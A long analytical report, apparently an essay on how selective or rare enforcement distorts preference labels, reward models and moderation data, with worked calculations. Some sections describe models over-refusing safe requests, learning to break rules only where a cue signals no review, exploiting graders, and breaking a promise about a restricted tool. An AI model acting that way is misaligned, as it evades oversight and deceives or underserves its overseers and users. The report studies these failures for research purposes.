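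A third kind of answer can therefore affect the order of the first two. Suppose the data also include clumsy answers that break the rule, and raters compare each pair of kinds equally often. All raters prefer the polished violations to the clumsy ones. Specialists always prefer rule-abiding answers to clumsy violations, but ordinary raters choose each half the time. Because the polished violations earn extra points by beating the clumsy ones, specialists would have to label about 47% of the pairs, instead of 29%, to put the rule-abiding answers first.

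### Raters who never received the rule

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, from 2022, is one of the most widely used collections of preference labels. For the harmlessness part, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers from a model and then compared two responses. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, point out that the workers had no definition of harm. Anthropic deliberately left the term undefined to get more varied data. The workers' questions ranged from violent crimes to what the model would write in alphabet soup.

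Chehbouni and colleagues read a random tenth of the 42,000 responses that workers had preferred as less harmful. They sorted them into three groups:

- 11.8% were acceptable, because the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful.
- 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question.
- 43.7% were harmful, and had won because the alternative was worse.

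Only one researcher read each conversation, so another team might get somewhat different figures. But a large share of harmful answers among the preferred ones is a serious problem for a reward model, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Comparing two harmful answers therefore doesn't teach the model that both are unacceptable.

The researchers then trained three small, older language models on the dataset using direct preference optimization, which learns from preference labels without a separate reward model. After training on only the helpfulness part, the models refused at most 1.4% of unsafe requests. With the full dataset, they refused 44% to 63% of unsafe requests, but also 16% to 34% of safe ones.

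Some of these mistakes were linked to particular words in the request. The version of GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe requests containing the term "African American" but only 30% of those containing "young". Words for some groups, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", were more common in the harmlessness part of the data, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpfulness part. When the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, GPT-2's refusals of safe requests fell from 34% to 23%.

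This resembles the "overdose" example, although the cue here was linked to the part of the dataset a request came from, not to its rater's expertise. The evidence is also mixed, because after the filtering GPT-2 refused fewer unsafe requests as well, and another model, Pythia, refused safe requests about as often as before.

Other developers have given raters specific rules. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) compares Anthropic's project with one at DeepMind, also from 2022. Anthropic chose its workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. DeepMind asked raters whether answers violated rules such as a ban on threatening statements or on financial advice. A rater can still misjudge whether something is financial advice, but the label concerns the rule DeepMind wanted to enforce.

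Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often preference labels contradict written principles. They had GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair better fit each of 21 principles for chatbots, then examined the pairs where at least one principle favored an answer and none favored the other. In the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data, the human labels went against this consensus 28.9% of the time. Reward models they trained on the data went against it about 22% of the time, so the models had learned much of the labelers' disagreement with the principles.

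Buyl and colleagues describe such labels as arbitrary, which seems too harsh for this dataset. The 28.9% measures disagreement between the crowdworkers' choices and principles that came from a later project, which the workers never saw. GPT-4o's own mistakes may also contribute to the figure. For PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that lists specific categories of harm, the figure was 14.4%. Clearer guidance may explain part of the difference, but the two datasets differ in many other ways.

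Even raters who receive rules may find them hard to follow. A Google rater quoted in Slashdot's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* complained that guidelines changed too quickly to enforce consistently. *Thomson* (2026) recommends checking draft guidelines against a list of common gaps before experts begin work, rather than discovering the gaps when experts return conflicting labels.

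### Disagreements about values

Raters can also disagree when they all understand the task. Zhang and colleagues studied HelpSteer2, where three to five people rated each pair, and MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. After leaving out cases where everyone had only a slight preference or none, they found opposing preferences on 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs.

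In samples of these pairs, answer length contributed to 44% of the disagreements in HelpSteer2 and 38% in MultiPref. Factual mistakes and other errors contributed to only 24% in HelpSteer2 and 14% in MultiPref. Most of the disagreements therefore seem to reflect taste or different readings of the request rather than carelessness.

Reward models trained on such data were about as confident when raters had disagreed as when raters had agreed. On MultiPref pairs that most raters had called a tie, a model trained on majority votes gave the answer it scored higher a 66% chance of winning on average, compared with 79% on pairs where raters agreed on a winner.

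Disagreement among raters who know a rule needs a different remedy from a rule that raters never received. When raters disagree about what the rule should permit, a majority vote discards the minority's real opinion. Collecting more votes won't help if raters don't know the rule, because their votes contain no opinion about it.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these causes. It used a dataset in which 123 people each judged the safety of a chatbot's responses in the same 350 conversations, along with labels from safety experts. A language model identified features of each conversation, such as whether the chatbot changed the subject. A program then found simple combinations of features that reproduced each person's labels, and the researchers compared these combinations with a similar model of the experts'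 labels.

Some raters misunderstood the task and marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's response. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered these responses safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them. Labels also differed between groups of raters. When a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, college-educated raters labeled the response unsafe, while those with a high school education or less labeled it safe.

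The labels alone can't prove the cause, because a rater who misread the instructions might make the same choices as one who rejected them. The method could still help find rules that raters don't know. The researchers looked for rules that a rater seemed to apply and the experts did not. An escalation-only rule should instead appear in the model of the experts' labels but not in the models of ordinary raters' labels. To find it, a developer would need expert labels on the same conversations, and the rule would have to depend on something visible in the text.

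Experts don't always agree either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) studied experts' ratings of AI answers about mental health, and attributes their disagreements to different frameworks for judging an answer. The earlier illustration assumed that specialists always choose the rule-abiding answer, which was optimistic. If they chose it 85% of the time, they would have to label 36% of the pairs, instead of 29%, to reverse the reward model's preference.

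### Treating rare labels as mistakes

Wang and colleagues developed a way to find wrong preference labels automatically. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dataset, shuffling the order of the examples each time. For each pair of answers, they averaged how much higher the models scored the one the rater chose. This average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, so the models scored the rejected answer higher on average despite having been trained on the opposite label.

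Many of these labels seem to be wrong. The researchers had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs. Its choices matched the human labels for 95.6% of the 500 pairs on which the ten models agreed most strongly with the human label, but for only 16.4% of the 500 on which they disagreed most strongly. Reward models trained only on the most doubtful fifth of the training data did worse than guessing, but models trained on the same data with the labels reversed were useful. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) similarly reports better results from training on a reliable subset than on the full dataset.

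Methods like these assume that the more common label is usually correct, but in the illustration with 10% specialist labels, the more common label is the wrong one. All ten reward models would learn to score the rule-breaking answer higher, so the specialists' labels would look like mistakes. Reversing every label that conflicted with the models' scores would raise the rule-breaking answer's share of wins from 63% to 100%. An outside judge such as GPT-4 could catch this only if it had been given the rule.

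*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured how label errors affect the finished model. The researchers treated a large reward model's choices as correct and corrupted a set share of them. They then trained a smaller model, with 770 million parameters, to write summaries and hold conversations. They measured performance as the share of its answers that the large reward model scored above the answers the small model gave before preference training.

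When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered this share by less than 10 points. When more than 40% were wrong, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong.

Gao and colleagues tested random errors, errors concentrated on answers of similar quality, and errors caused by an imprecise reward model. All three did similar harm at the same error rate, but none was tied to a particular rule or topic. Systematic errors that are tied to one usually do more damage than random errors. In the illustration, 63% of the labels favor the wrong answer. If such pairs make up 1% of a dataset, they add only 0.63 percentage points to its overall error rate. Based on Gao and colleagues' results, average performance would barely change, even though the reward model has learned the rule backwards.

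### Correct labels and missing comparisons

A reward model can learn the wrong lesson even if raters know the rules and apply them correctly. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happened with OpenAI's own data. The annotators had worked with similar safety policies for months and had detailed instructions. For each request, they rated four answers from 1 to 7. These labels made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

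The first assistant trained with this reward model refused every safe request in the test set. The instructions called for a variety of answers but didn't specify how often a safe request should include a refusal as a bad example, and only a third of them did. As a result, the data contained three times as many refusals ranked high as ranked low, and the reward model scored an unnecessary refusal almost as high as a helpful answer. The researchers corrected this by adding a refusal, ranked as a poor answer, to every safe request.

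Specialists who rarely apply a rule could leave a similar gap. Even if all their labels are right, the data may contain too few pairs in which an answer loses for breaking the rule.

Mu and colleagues also found gaps in the instructions. For requests about self-harm, some annotators preferred answers with the number of a US suicide hotline, which is little help to people elsewhere. Finding such problems took weekly audits of the annotators' labels, and correcting them could mean discarding data or collecting it again.

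Their alternative, rule-based rewards, applies the written rules while the assistant is being trained. A language model acts as a grader and estimates the probability that simple statements about an answer are true, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". The system combines these estimates with the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

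Each φ is one of the grader's estimates or a combination of them, and each w is a weight. The researchers set the weights using artificial examples of good and bad answers, so that answers that are better under the rules receive higher totals. They needed human labels for only 518 answers, and they used those labels to improve the grader's instructions.

In a blind comparison, members of the research team judged answers to 70 requests that the assistant should refuse and 283 that it should answer:

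| Training data for the assistant's reward | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness labels and corrected human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness labels and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards gave a better balance between avoiding unsafe answers and answering safe requests, although the human labels prevented more unsafe answers. Rules are also easier to update than labels. Adding rule-based rewards to a reward model trained on outdated safety data made the assistant safer and led it to refuse fewer safe requests.

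With this method, the chance that a violation lowers an answer's reward depends on the grader rather than on which rater sees the answer. The smallest grader judged the statements correctly 44% of the time and the largest 94%. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits rules that can be split into explicit, easily judged statements. A grader can check whether an answer contains an apology, but it may be no better than an ordinary rater at recognizing a dangerous combination of medicines.

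## What reinforcement learning teaches when penalties are occasional

In reinforcement learning, the assistant produces answers, the training software scores them, and training makes answers with above-average scores more likely. If the scores come from a reward model that has learned a rule backwards, the assistant learns it backwards too. An assistant can also learn to break a rule because specialists see so few of its answers, even if they judge those few correctly.

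Suppose an answer that breaks a rule earns 1 point more than an answer that follows it, because users like it better. If a specialist catches the violation, the answer loses 5 points. With an enforcement rate of e, the average net reward for a violation is

1 − 5e

When 10% of violations are penalized, 90 of every 100 earn +1 and the other 10 earn −4, which averages +0.5. Training therefore reinforces the violation, even though the penalty is five times the gain. The break-even rate is 20%, the gain divided by the penalty. To deter violations, the penalty would have to exceed 10 points at a 10% rate and 50 points at a 2% rate.

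Reinforcement learning can make a violation more common because it tends to occur in answers that are rewarded for other reasons. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a toy reinforcement learning experiment with a model that chooses from a fixed list of actions. In it, traits became more common when they tended to occur in high-quality, well-rewarded actions, and less common when they tended to occur in poor ones. If answers that recommend a forbidden combination of medicines are also the most complete, rewarding completeness makes the recommendation more common.

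### How quickly the behavior changes

In the simplest case, one adjustable number θ determines how often the model breaks the rule. Let π be that frequency, θ its log-odds, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The average change in one step is then

Δθ = η · π(1 − π) · (1 − 5e)

The last factor determines the direction, and π(1 − π) makes rare behaviors slow to change. At a constant enforcement rate below 20%, a model that initially breaks the rule 1% of the time needs about eight times as many steps to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%. The same factor also slows the correction of a rare violation when enforcement is strict. If a model breaks the rule in 1% of its answers and specialists catch a tenth of those, it receives one penalty per 1,000 answers.

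*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related formula, which multiplies how common a behavior is before reinforcement learning by its average advantage under the reward. The report says that combining the two predicted more accurately how a language model's behaviors would change. Beam's developers used these predictions to design filters and reward changes against habits such as unnecessary formatting. Software can presumably detect unnecessary formatting in every answer, but it can't detect a violation that only a specialist would recognize.

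Some training methods also shift the break-even rate. GRPO, a common one, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. In its standard form, it then divides the difference by the spread of rewards in the group. A large penalty increases the spread, so dividing by it weakens the penalty's effect. In a group of eight answers, four of which break the rule, the division raises the break-even rate in this example from 20% to about 32%.

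### A cue that marks the enforced cases

Enforcement is rarely equally likely in every case. Suppose a visible cue, such as a famous name in the request, marks cases where specialists catch 90% of violations. A violation in those cases nets an average of 1 − 4.5 = −3.5. In all other cases they catch 2%, and a violation nets an average of 1 − 0.1 = +0.9. The best policy is to follow the rule when the cue is present and break it otherwise.

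A higher overall enforcement rate doesn't necessarily change this. The table shows the average reward per case for three policies, depending on how common the cue is.

| | Cue in 10% of cases | Cue in 25% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Overall enforcement rate | 10.8% | 24% |
| Always follow the rule | 0 | 0 |
| Always break the rule | +0.46 | −0.20 |
| Follow it only when the cue is present | +0.81 | +0.68 |

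In the last column, the overall rate is above 20%, so always following the rule earns more than always breaking it. A developer who looked only at that average might conclude that the penalty was large enough. But the policy that depends on the cue still earns the most, and to learn it the model only needs to be able to detect the cue, without any idea of specialists or review queues.

### Penalties that remove a model altogether

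These sums assume that training averages over many answers and that penalties fall on them independently. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study a different process, in which an environment keeps or discards whole copies of an agent. Each copy chooses between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation the environment rewards only one of these choices, the same one for every copy, and only the copies that made it reproduce.

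Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%. A single copy has the best chance of a reward if it always chooses the task. But if every copy does so, they all disappear the first time the environment rewards conduct. Brennan and colleagues prove that the population grows fastest in the long run when 80% of copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct. A copy that chooses at random in these proportions is rewarded only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

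In Brennan and colleagues' model, an enforcement rate of 10% would therefore produce good conduct about 10% of the time, whereas in the expected-penalty calculation it produces none. The calculation is probably the better guide to ordinary training, where thousands of separately graded answers contribute to each update. Their model may be more relevant to a company that withdraws every copy of an assistant after a public failure. It also depends on outcomes being all-or-nothing, and the best mixture can change when that assumption is relaxed.

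The paper also analyzes agents that give the task and the rule fixed weights. As the task becomes more valuable, such an agent becomes almost certain to choose it, even where people never reward that choice. The expected-penalty calculation has the same weakness. If the gain in the earlier example rose from 1 to 6, breaking the rule would bring a net gain even if specialists caught every violation.

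An agent that learns from experience does better, but later training can undo what it has learned. For example, suppose an agent estimates how often people reward each choice, starting as if it had seen one reward for each. After 90 rewards for conduct and 10 for the task, it chooses conduct 89% of the time. Another 20 rewards for the task alone would raise the chance of a violation from 11% to 25%, and 80 would raise it to 50%. With ten times as much earlier experience, it would take 800 to reach 50%. Brennan and colleagues find the same proportional relationship, and note that an agent with a limited memory is more vulnerable. They tested their ideas on small neural networks, and say the results don't establish that deployed language models work the same way.

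### Reading a missing penalty as zero

When no specialist has reviewed a violation, the training software has to fill in a number for the missing penalty. The +0.5 in the first example comes from entering zero. If the software instead used the average penalty from the violations that specialists had reviewed, which is 5 points, a violation would net 1 − 5 = −4, and the model would learn to follow the rule rather than break it.

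In 2024, Parisi and colleagues introduced Monitored Markov Decision Processes, a formal framework for such problems. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, describes an agent that acts, moves from one state to another and always sees its reward. The monitored version adds a monitor, which controls what the agent sees of that reward. According to *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025), the agent receives either a number that stands in for the true reward or the symbol ⊥, which means the reward is unobservable. The monitor can have its own states, actions and rewards. For example, an agent might be able to switch the monitor on but lose some reward for doing so.

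The symbol distinguishes a case with no penalty from a case nobody checked, which many moderation records fail to do. It also distinguishes this problem from sparse rewards, where the agent sees every reward and nearly all of them are truly zero. According to *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), earlier formal work on feedback from human raters treats the reward as either always or never observable. Escalation falls between these extremes because whether anyone sees a violation depends partly on chance.

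Estimating the missing rewards leads to the best policy in the long run if several conditions hold:

- The rewards that appear are accurate.
- Every relevant action has some chance of being tried and of having its reward appear.
- For a given action in a given situation, the chance that the reward appears doesn't depend on its size.

The average of the visible rewards then approaches the true average as the number of trials grows, but this may take a long time. At an enforcement rate of 2%, an agent has to break the rule about 1,000 times for specialists to review 20 violations.

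More trials don't help if some rewards never appear. The 2025 paper on generalization calls problems of this kind, such as one in which rewards are never observable, "hopeless". The agent can only extrapolate from other cases or rely on the written rule, as with violations that nobody ever records.

The last condition in the list is the hardest to meet, because people escalate cases they already think are violations. Suppose the 1,000 near-identical posts from the earlier example were an assistant's answers. As before, 300 break the rule, and specialists see 60 of those and 10 of the harmless ones. The gain from such an answer is still 1 point, and the penalty is still 5.

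| How the software treats unreviewed answers | Average penalty | Net reward |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as having no penalty | 0.30 | +0.70 |
| Estimates from the 70 reviewed answers | 4.29 | −3.29 |
| True average | 1.50 | −0.50 |

Here the estimate still leads the model to avoid such answers, as it should. But if the gain were 2 points, the true net reward would be +0.50 and the estimate would be −2.29, so the model would learn to refuse requests it should usually answer.

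An agent that controls its own monitor can sometimes avoid this problem by taking an action just to get information. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a small world with a large coin and a nearer, smaller one, whose values the agent sees only after pressing a button. Many algorithms explore by assuming that anything unknown is valuable. An agent using one of them considers both coins equally promising and takes the nearer one. It never learns that the large coin is worth more, because it would first have to press the button, which earns no reward in itself. An assistant in training usually can't send its own answers to a specialist, so its developers have to decide which answers are worth the cost of a specialist's review.

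### Following the grader or the written rule

The calculations so far assume that the model responds only to the rewards it has received. A capable model may also have beliefs about what its grader (the process that scores its answers) rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests how much such beliefs affect behavior. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

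The difficulty is that a model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark and colleagues therefore made the two conflict:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a fictional world in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European law.
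2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how much more often each style appeared when the grader was the one that preferred it.

A model that learns only what the grader likes might assume that users like the same things, which is why including a second authority that disagrees with the grader matters. The styles were neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks.

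The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users and leadership. Results for conflicts between two authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little during training.

Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty and the grader rewarded task completion, or the reverse.

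| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to how often the later version broke its promise before reading any of the documents, so most of the change in that version came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. Both rates for the earlier version were well below its starting rate, perhaps because documents about honesty made the subject more prominent whatever preferences they described.

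The method also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. After gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, was trained to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored, its average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that a model based on Kimi K2.5 changed far less after similar training.

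The o3 results all come from one training run, and the effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. The difference could come from the models or from how their developers trained them.

For an escalation-only rule, the written rule corresponds to the leadership's preference, and the actual training rewards correspond to the grader's. The o3 experiments suggest that a model can know what its developers want and still follow the grader when the two conflict. They also suggest a less discouraging possibility, that a model might obey a rule more often than its own history of penalties would justify if it believed the grader penalized violations, much as the later o3 version mostly kept its promise when it believed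 the grader rewarded honesty. The experiments changed what the models believed about rewards but not how often penalties occurred, so they can't show which effect would dominate under occasional enforcement.

### Varied training

Developers train large models on many kinds of task, each with its own rules and graders. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework to explain why traits become more or less common during such training. It predicts that more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward, if total computing power stays the same. A trick that works in only one of 100 environments is reinforced in about 1% of the training, while a general strategy can be reinforced throughout.

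*Physics of RL* presents a similar hypothesis based on a toy model. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is very unlikely at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominant. The less likely it is initially, the more variety this takes.

Following every written rule is also a general strategy, so variety alone doesn't favor breaking rules. If graders consistently enforced the rules in all 100 environments, following the rules and seeking reward would earn the same. But suppose ten of the environments have a rule that specialists enforce only 2% of the time, and breaking it earns 0.9 points more per case than following it. Doing whatever earns reward would then earn an average of 0.09 points more across the 100 environments than following every rule. This is an inference from the prediction, since neither van der Weij and colleagues nor Højmark and colleagues varied an escalation rate.

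### Whether a few penalties can teach a whole rule

The calculations with a cue treat the two kinds of case as separate. But training a neural network on one case also affects how it responds to others, so penalizing one dangerous medical answer could make similar answers less likely even where no specialist would see them.

OpenAI researchers found that a small amount of training can have broad effects of this kind. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small share of conversations targeting traits such as honesty and openness to correction into ordinary training tasks. Their model did better than a comparison model trained with the same computing power on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception, cheating on tasks and harmful advice.

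Training on the health conversations alone also improved behavior outside health, and training without any health or science conversations improved performance on health evaluations. The trained model was harder to push into bad behavior with hostile prompts, and further training on bad medical advice did less damage to its behavior in other areas. In *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026), Samyani and Jozdien report reproducing the main results on an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but getting much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

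These results make it plausible that a model could learn a whole rule from the few cases specialists review. But nothing in the published account suggests that the ordinary tasks rewarded dishonesty, so little else in training counteracted the conversations about honesty. With an escalation-only rule, every unreviewed violation earns a reward for the same behavior that specialists penalize.

Which influence is stronger may depend on when training stops. In the earlier table, where the cue appears in 25% of cases, a model that hasn't yet learned to use the cue does better by always following the rule. If it settles on this, it will seldom produce the unenforced violations that would earn more reward, and they will return slowly because of the factor π(1 − π). If it never produces any, training can't reinforce them. A model that already breaks the rule often, or that explores widely, would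 discover the exception sooner. Correct examples can also make the cue easier to learn, as Clarke and colleagues found when they mixed contrasting data into fine-tuning.

A direct test would train two copies of a model under the same written rule and the same overall enforcement rate of 24%. Penalties would fall at random for one copy and be concentrated on cases with the cue for the other. Based on the expected-penalty sum, the first copy should follow the rule everywhere, and the second should eventually break it whenever the cue is absent. If both copies still followed the rule without the cue after long training, the model would have generalized from the penalties it received.

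## Ways to correct for selective enforcement

Moderation records alone aren't enough to calculate the enforcement rate, so every correction needs either new information or an assumption. Getting new information mostly means more work for specialists. Making assumptions takes less work, but many of them don't hold for rules that are enforced only after escalation.

### Random audits

In a random audit, specialists review posts chosen at random, whether or not anyone reported them. The main assumption is that the specialists judge those posts correctly.

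Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 posts break a rule and the records contain 200 of these violations. The other 99,800 posts include the 1,800 that nobody recorded. If specialists audit a random 2,000 of those posts, they will find about 36 violations. Scaling this up, as in the Begg and Greenes correction, gives

missed violations = 99,800 × 36/2,000 ≈ 1,796

enforcement rate = 200 / (200 + 1,796) ≈ 10%

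The specialists could easily have found as few as 24 violations or as many as 48 by chance, so a rough 95% range for the enforcement rate is 8% to 14%. The audit also gives engineers 36 examples of violations that ordinary review missed and 1,964 posts that someone with the authority to apply the rule has cleared.

The main drawback of this audit is the time it would take, about 330 hours at ten minutes per post. If violations were ten times rarer, specialists would have to review 20,000 posts to find 36, which is nearly two years of full-time work for one person. Estimating the rate separately for each language would take an audit of similar size in each.

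The specialists' own mistakes also distort the estimate more when violations are rare. If they wrongly found a violation in 0.5% of harmless posts, they would count about 10 extra violations in the first audit, and the estimated enforcement rate would be 8%. In the audit of 20,000 posts, they would count about 100 extra, and the estimate would fall from 10% to 3%.

For a rule such as the one on veiled threats, a random post also lacks the context that usually comes with an escalation, such as a partner organization's explanation of who the writer is. Unless the specialists find this out for themselves, they will miss some violations, and the audit will make enforcement look better than it is.

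### Auditing suspicious posts more heavily

Specialists find more violations per hour if they focus on posts that a model flags as suspicious. In the same example, suppose the model flags 9,800 of the unrecorded posts, and these contain two thirds of the missed violations.

| | Suspicious posts | Other unrecorded posts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 9,800 | 90,000 |
| Missed violations | 1,200 | 600 |
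| Posts audited | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Violations the audit finds | about 122 | about 7 |
| Posts that each audited post represents | 9.8 | 90 |

The estimate of missed violations is 122 × 9.8 + 7 × 90, or about 1,800, which is correct. The specialists find 129 violations instead of 36 with the same amount of work. The estimate of the enforcement rate improves less, because each violation found among the other posts still adds 90 to the total. Reaching the same precision as before would take about a quarter fewer reviews, similar to what Wei and colleagues saved on Reddit.

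Engineers have to record each post's probability of being drawn. If they treated the 2,000 posts as a simple random sample, they would estimate 6,400 missed violations and an enforcement rate of 3%. They also shouldn't set the probability to zero for posts that the model classifies as safe, since these can include the kinds of violation that reviewers usually miss.

### Recording what nobody checked

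Some platforms may already have useful information that they don't store. Bekker and Davis give the example of doctors who test both ill and healthy patients but record only the positive results.

A platform can correct for selective enforcement by storing a separate label for each rule, with "not checked against this rule" as one of the options. Engineers could add these labels to many old records if they knew which rules frontline reviewers were allowed to apply at the time. It would also help to store the reason for each review, such as a user report, a partner's report or a random audit.

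The extra storage is cheap, but somebody has to work out which rules each version of the instructions covered. The main limitation is that we still don't know whether a post labeled "not checked" broke the rule. A classifier trained only on checked posts can still be badly wrong. For the 1,000 near-identical posts, it learned a score of 0.86 instead of 0.30.

Keeping the context that specialists used could help with those posts, because the writer's history separates the 300 real threats from the 700 jokes and quarrels. But if only escalated posts have notes on this context, a model could learn to treat any note as evidence of a threat, since 60 of the 70 posts that reached a specialist in that example were violations. To prevent this, the platform would have to collect the same context for some posts that nobody escalated. The notes may also name at-risk activists and organizations, which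 is a good reason to limit who can use them.

### Asking experts about the most useful posts

In active learning, a model helps choose which examples people label next. The aim is to train a good classifier with few labels. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a version that Google uses to find advertisements that break its policies:

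1. A language model reads a description of the problem, such as clickbait, and labels a large set of ads.
2. Software groups similar ads and looks for places where the groups labeled "clickbait" and "benign" overlap. From these it picks pairs of ads that are very similar but have different labels.
3. Experts label the pairs. Engineers use some of these labels to fine-tune the model and the rest to test it.
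4. The new model labels the ads again, and the process repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or stops improving.

The researchers compared this process with ordinary training on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers. They measured agreement using kappa, a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| | Simpler task | Harder task |
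|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowdworkers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Larger model, crowdworkers' labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model, experts' labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Smaller model, crowdworkers' labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model, experts' labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The larger model, with 3.25 billion parameters, improved a great deal with only about 400 expert labels on the simpler task and 250 on the harder one. The smaller model, with 1.8 billion, did no better than before but needed far fewer labels. These experiments therefore cut the number of labels a few hundredfold. The 10,000 in the title refers to larger models in Google's production systems, for which the post gives no detailed results.

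The experiment changed both who labeled the ads and which ads they labeled, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. Krause and Chang also say that the method reliably beats crowdworkers' labels only if agreement among the experts is above a kappa of about 0.8. Specialists may not reach that level of agreement on veiled threats.

The first model works from a written description instead of a platform's records, but it can have its own gaps. If it labels a coded threat and everything similar as benign, there is no overlap between benign and violating labels, so the experts never see the threat. The chosen ads are also a poor basis for estimating prevalence, because about 40% of them were violations, compared with fewer than 1% of ads in normal traffic.

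### When people decline to label

In *SEL-BALD*, Gao, Yin and Saar-Tsechansky study active learning when people may refuse to label a case, as when an insurance investigator decides that a claim isn't worth pursuing. Active learning usually assumes that people will label every case they receive. In the experiments, examining a case costs 1 unit and labeling it costs 5 more.

Their methods train a second model to predict which cases people will agree to label. The software then prefers cases that would be informative and are likely to get a label, with some extra weight on cases that would reveal more about people's habits. On artificial data with a budget of 450 units, the results were:

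| Method | Budget spent on examining cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 91% | 78% |
| Active learning that ignores refusals | 95% | 55% |
| The best of the new methods | 53% | 99% |

The budget covered only about 8 labels with random selection, compared with about 42 with the best method. Active learning that ignored refusals did worst because it kept selecting cases that people would not label.

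The 99% applies only to cases that people sometimes label, because the researchers' test excluded any case that people always refuse to label. Those excluded cases matter most for an escalation-only rule. If software sent possible veiled threats to frontline reviewers who couldn't rule on them, it would learn that these requests wasted money and stop sending them. The platform would have to send the requests to people with the authority to answer.

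### Panels for disputed decisions

A second opinion can correct mistakes by individual reviewers. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built a system for Reddit that predicts how each moderator on a team would decide a case. When it expects disagreement, it recommends a vote by several moderators.

The researchers used existing labels to simulate panels. A second person judged each selected comment, and a third broke any tie. On a dataset of 107,620 comments rated for toxicity, sending just over 30% of cases to a panel made decisions about as consistent as sending all of them. In a more realistic test, where crowdworkers applied a rule against rudeness from the subreddit r/ChangeMyView, about 60% of cases had to go to a panel to achieve this.

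Selecting cases where the first decision conflicted with the predicted majority worked best. Selecting the most divisive cases did little to improve consistency, because a panel of three drawn from an evenly split team may well side with the minority.

Moderators interviewed for the study worried about the extra work and the delay. One pointed out that if an answer takes three days, the post no longer matters. Another doubted that building consensus was always worth the effort.

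Panels do little to help when frontline reviewers lack the authority to enforce a rule. If every reviewer follows the same instructions and clears the same veiled threat, no disagreement triggers a panel. Panels could be more useful among specialists, whose judgments sometimes conflict, as the Oversight Board's did over the video of the Scottish councillor.

### Sending cases up instead of ruling on them

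A platform can train a model to decide which posts a specialist should see. Sending a post to a specialist requires less certainty than removing it. If missing a violation is 20 times as bad as using a specialist's time for one review, it is worth reviewing any post with more than a 5% chance of breaking the rule.

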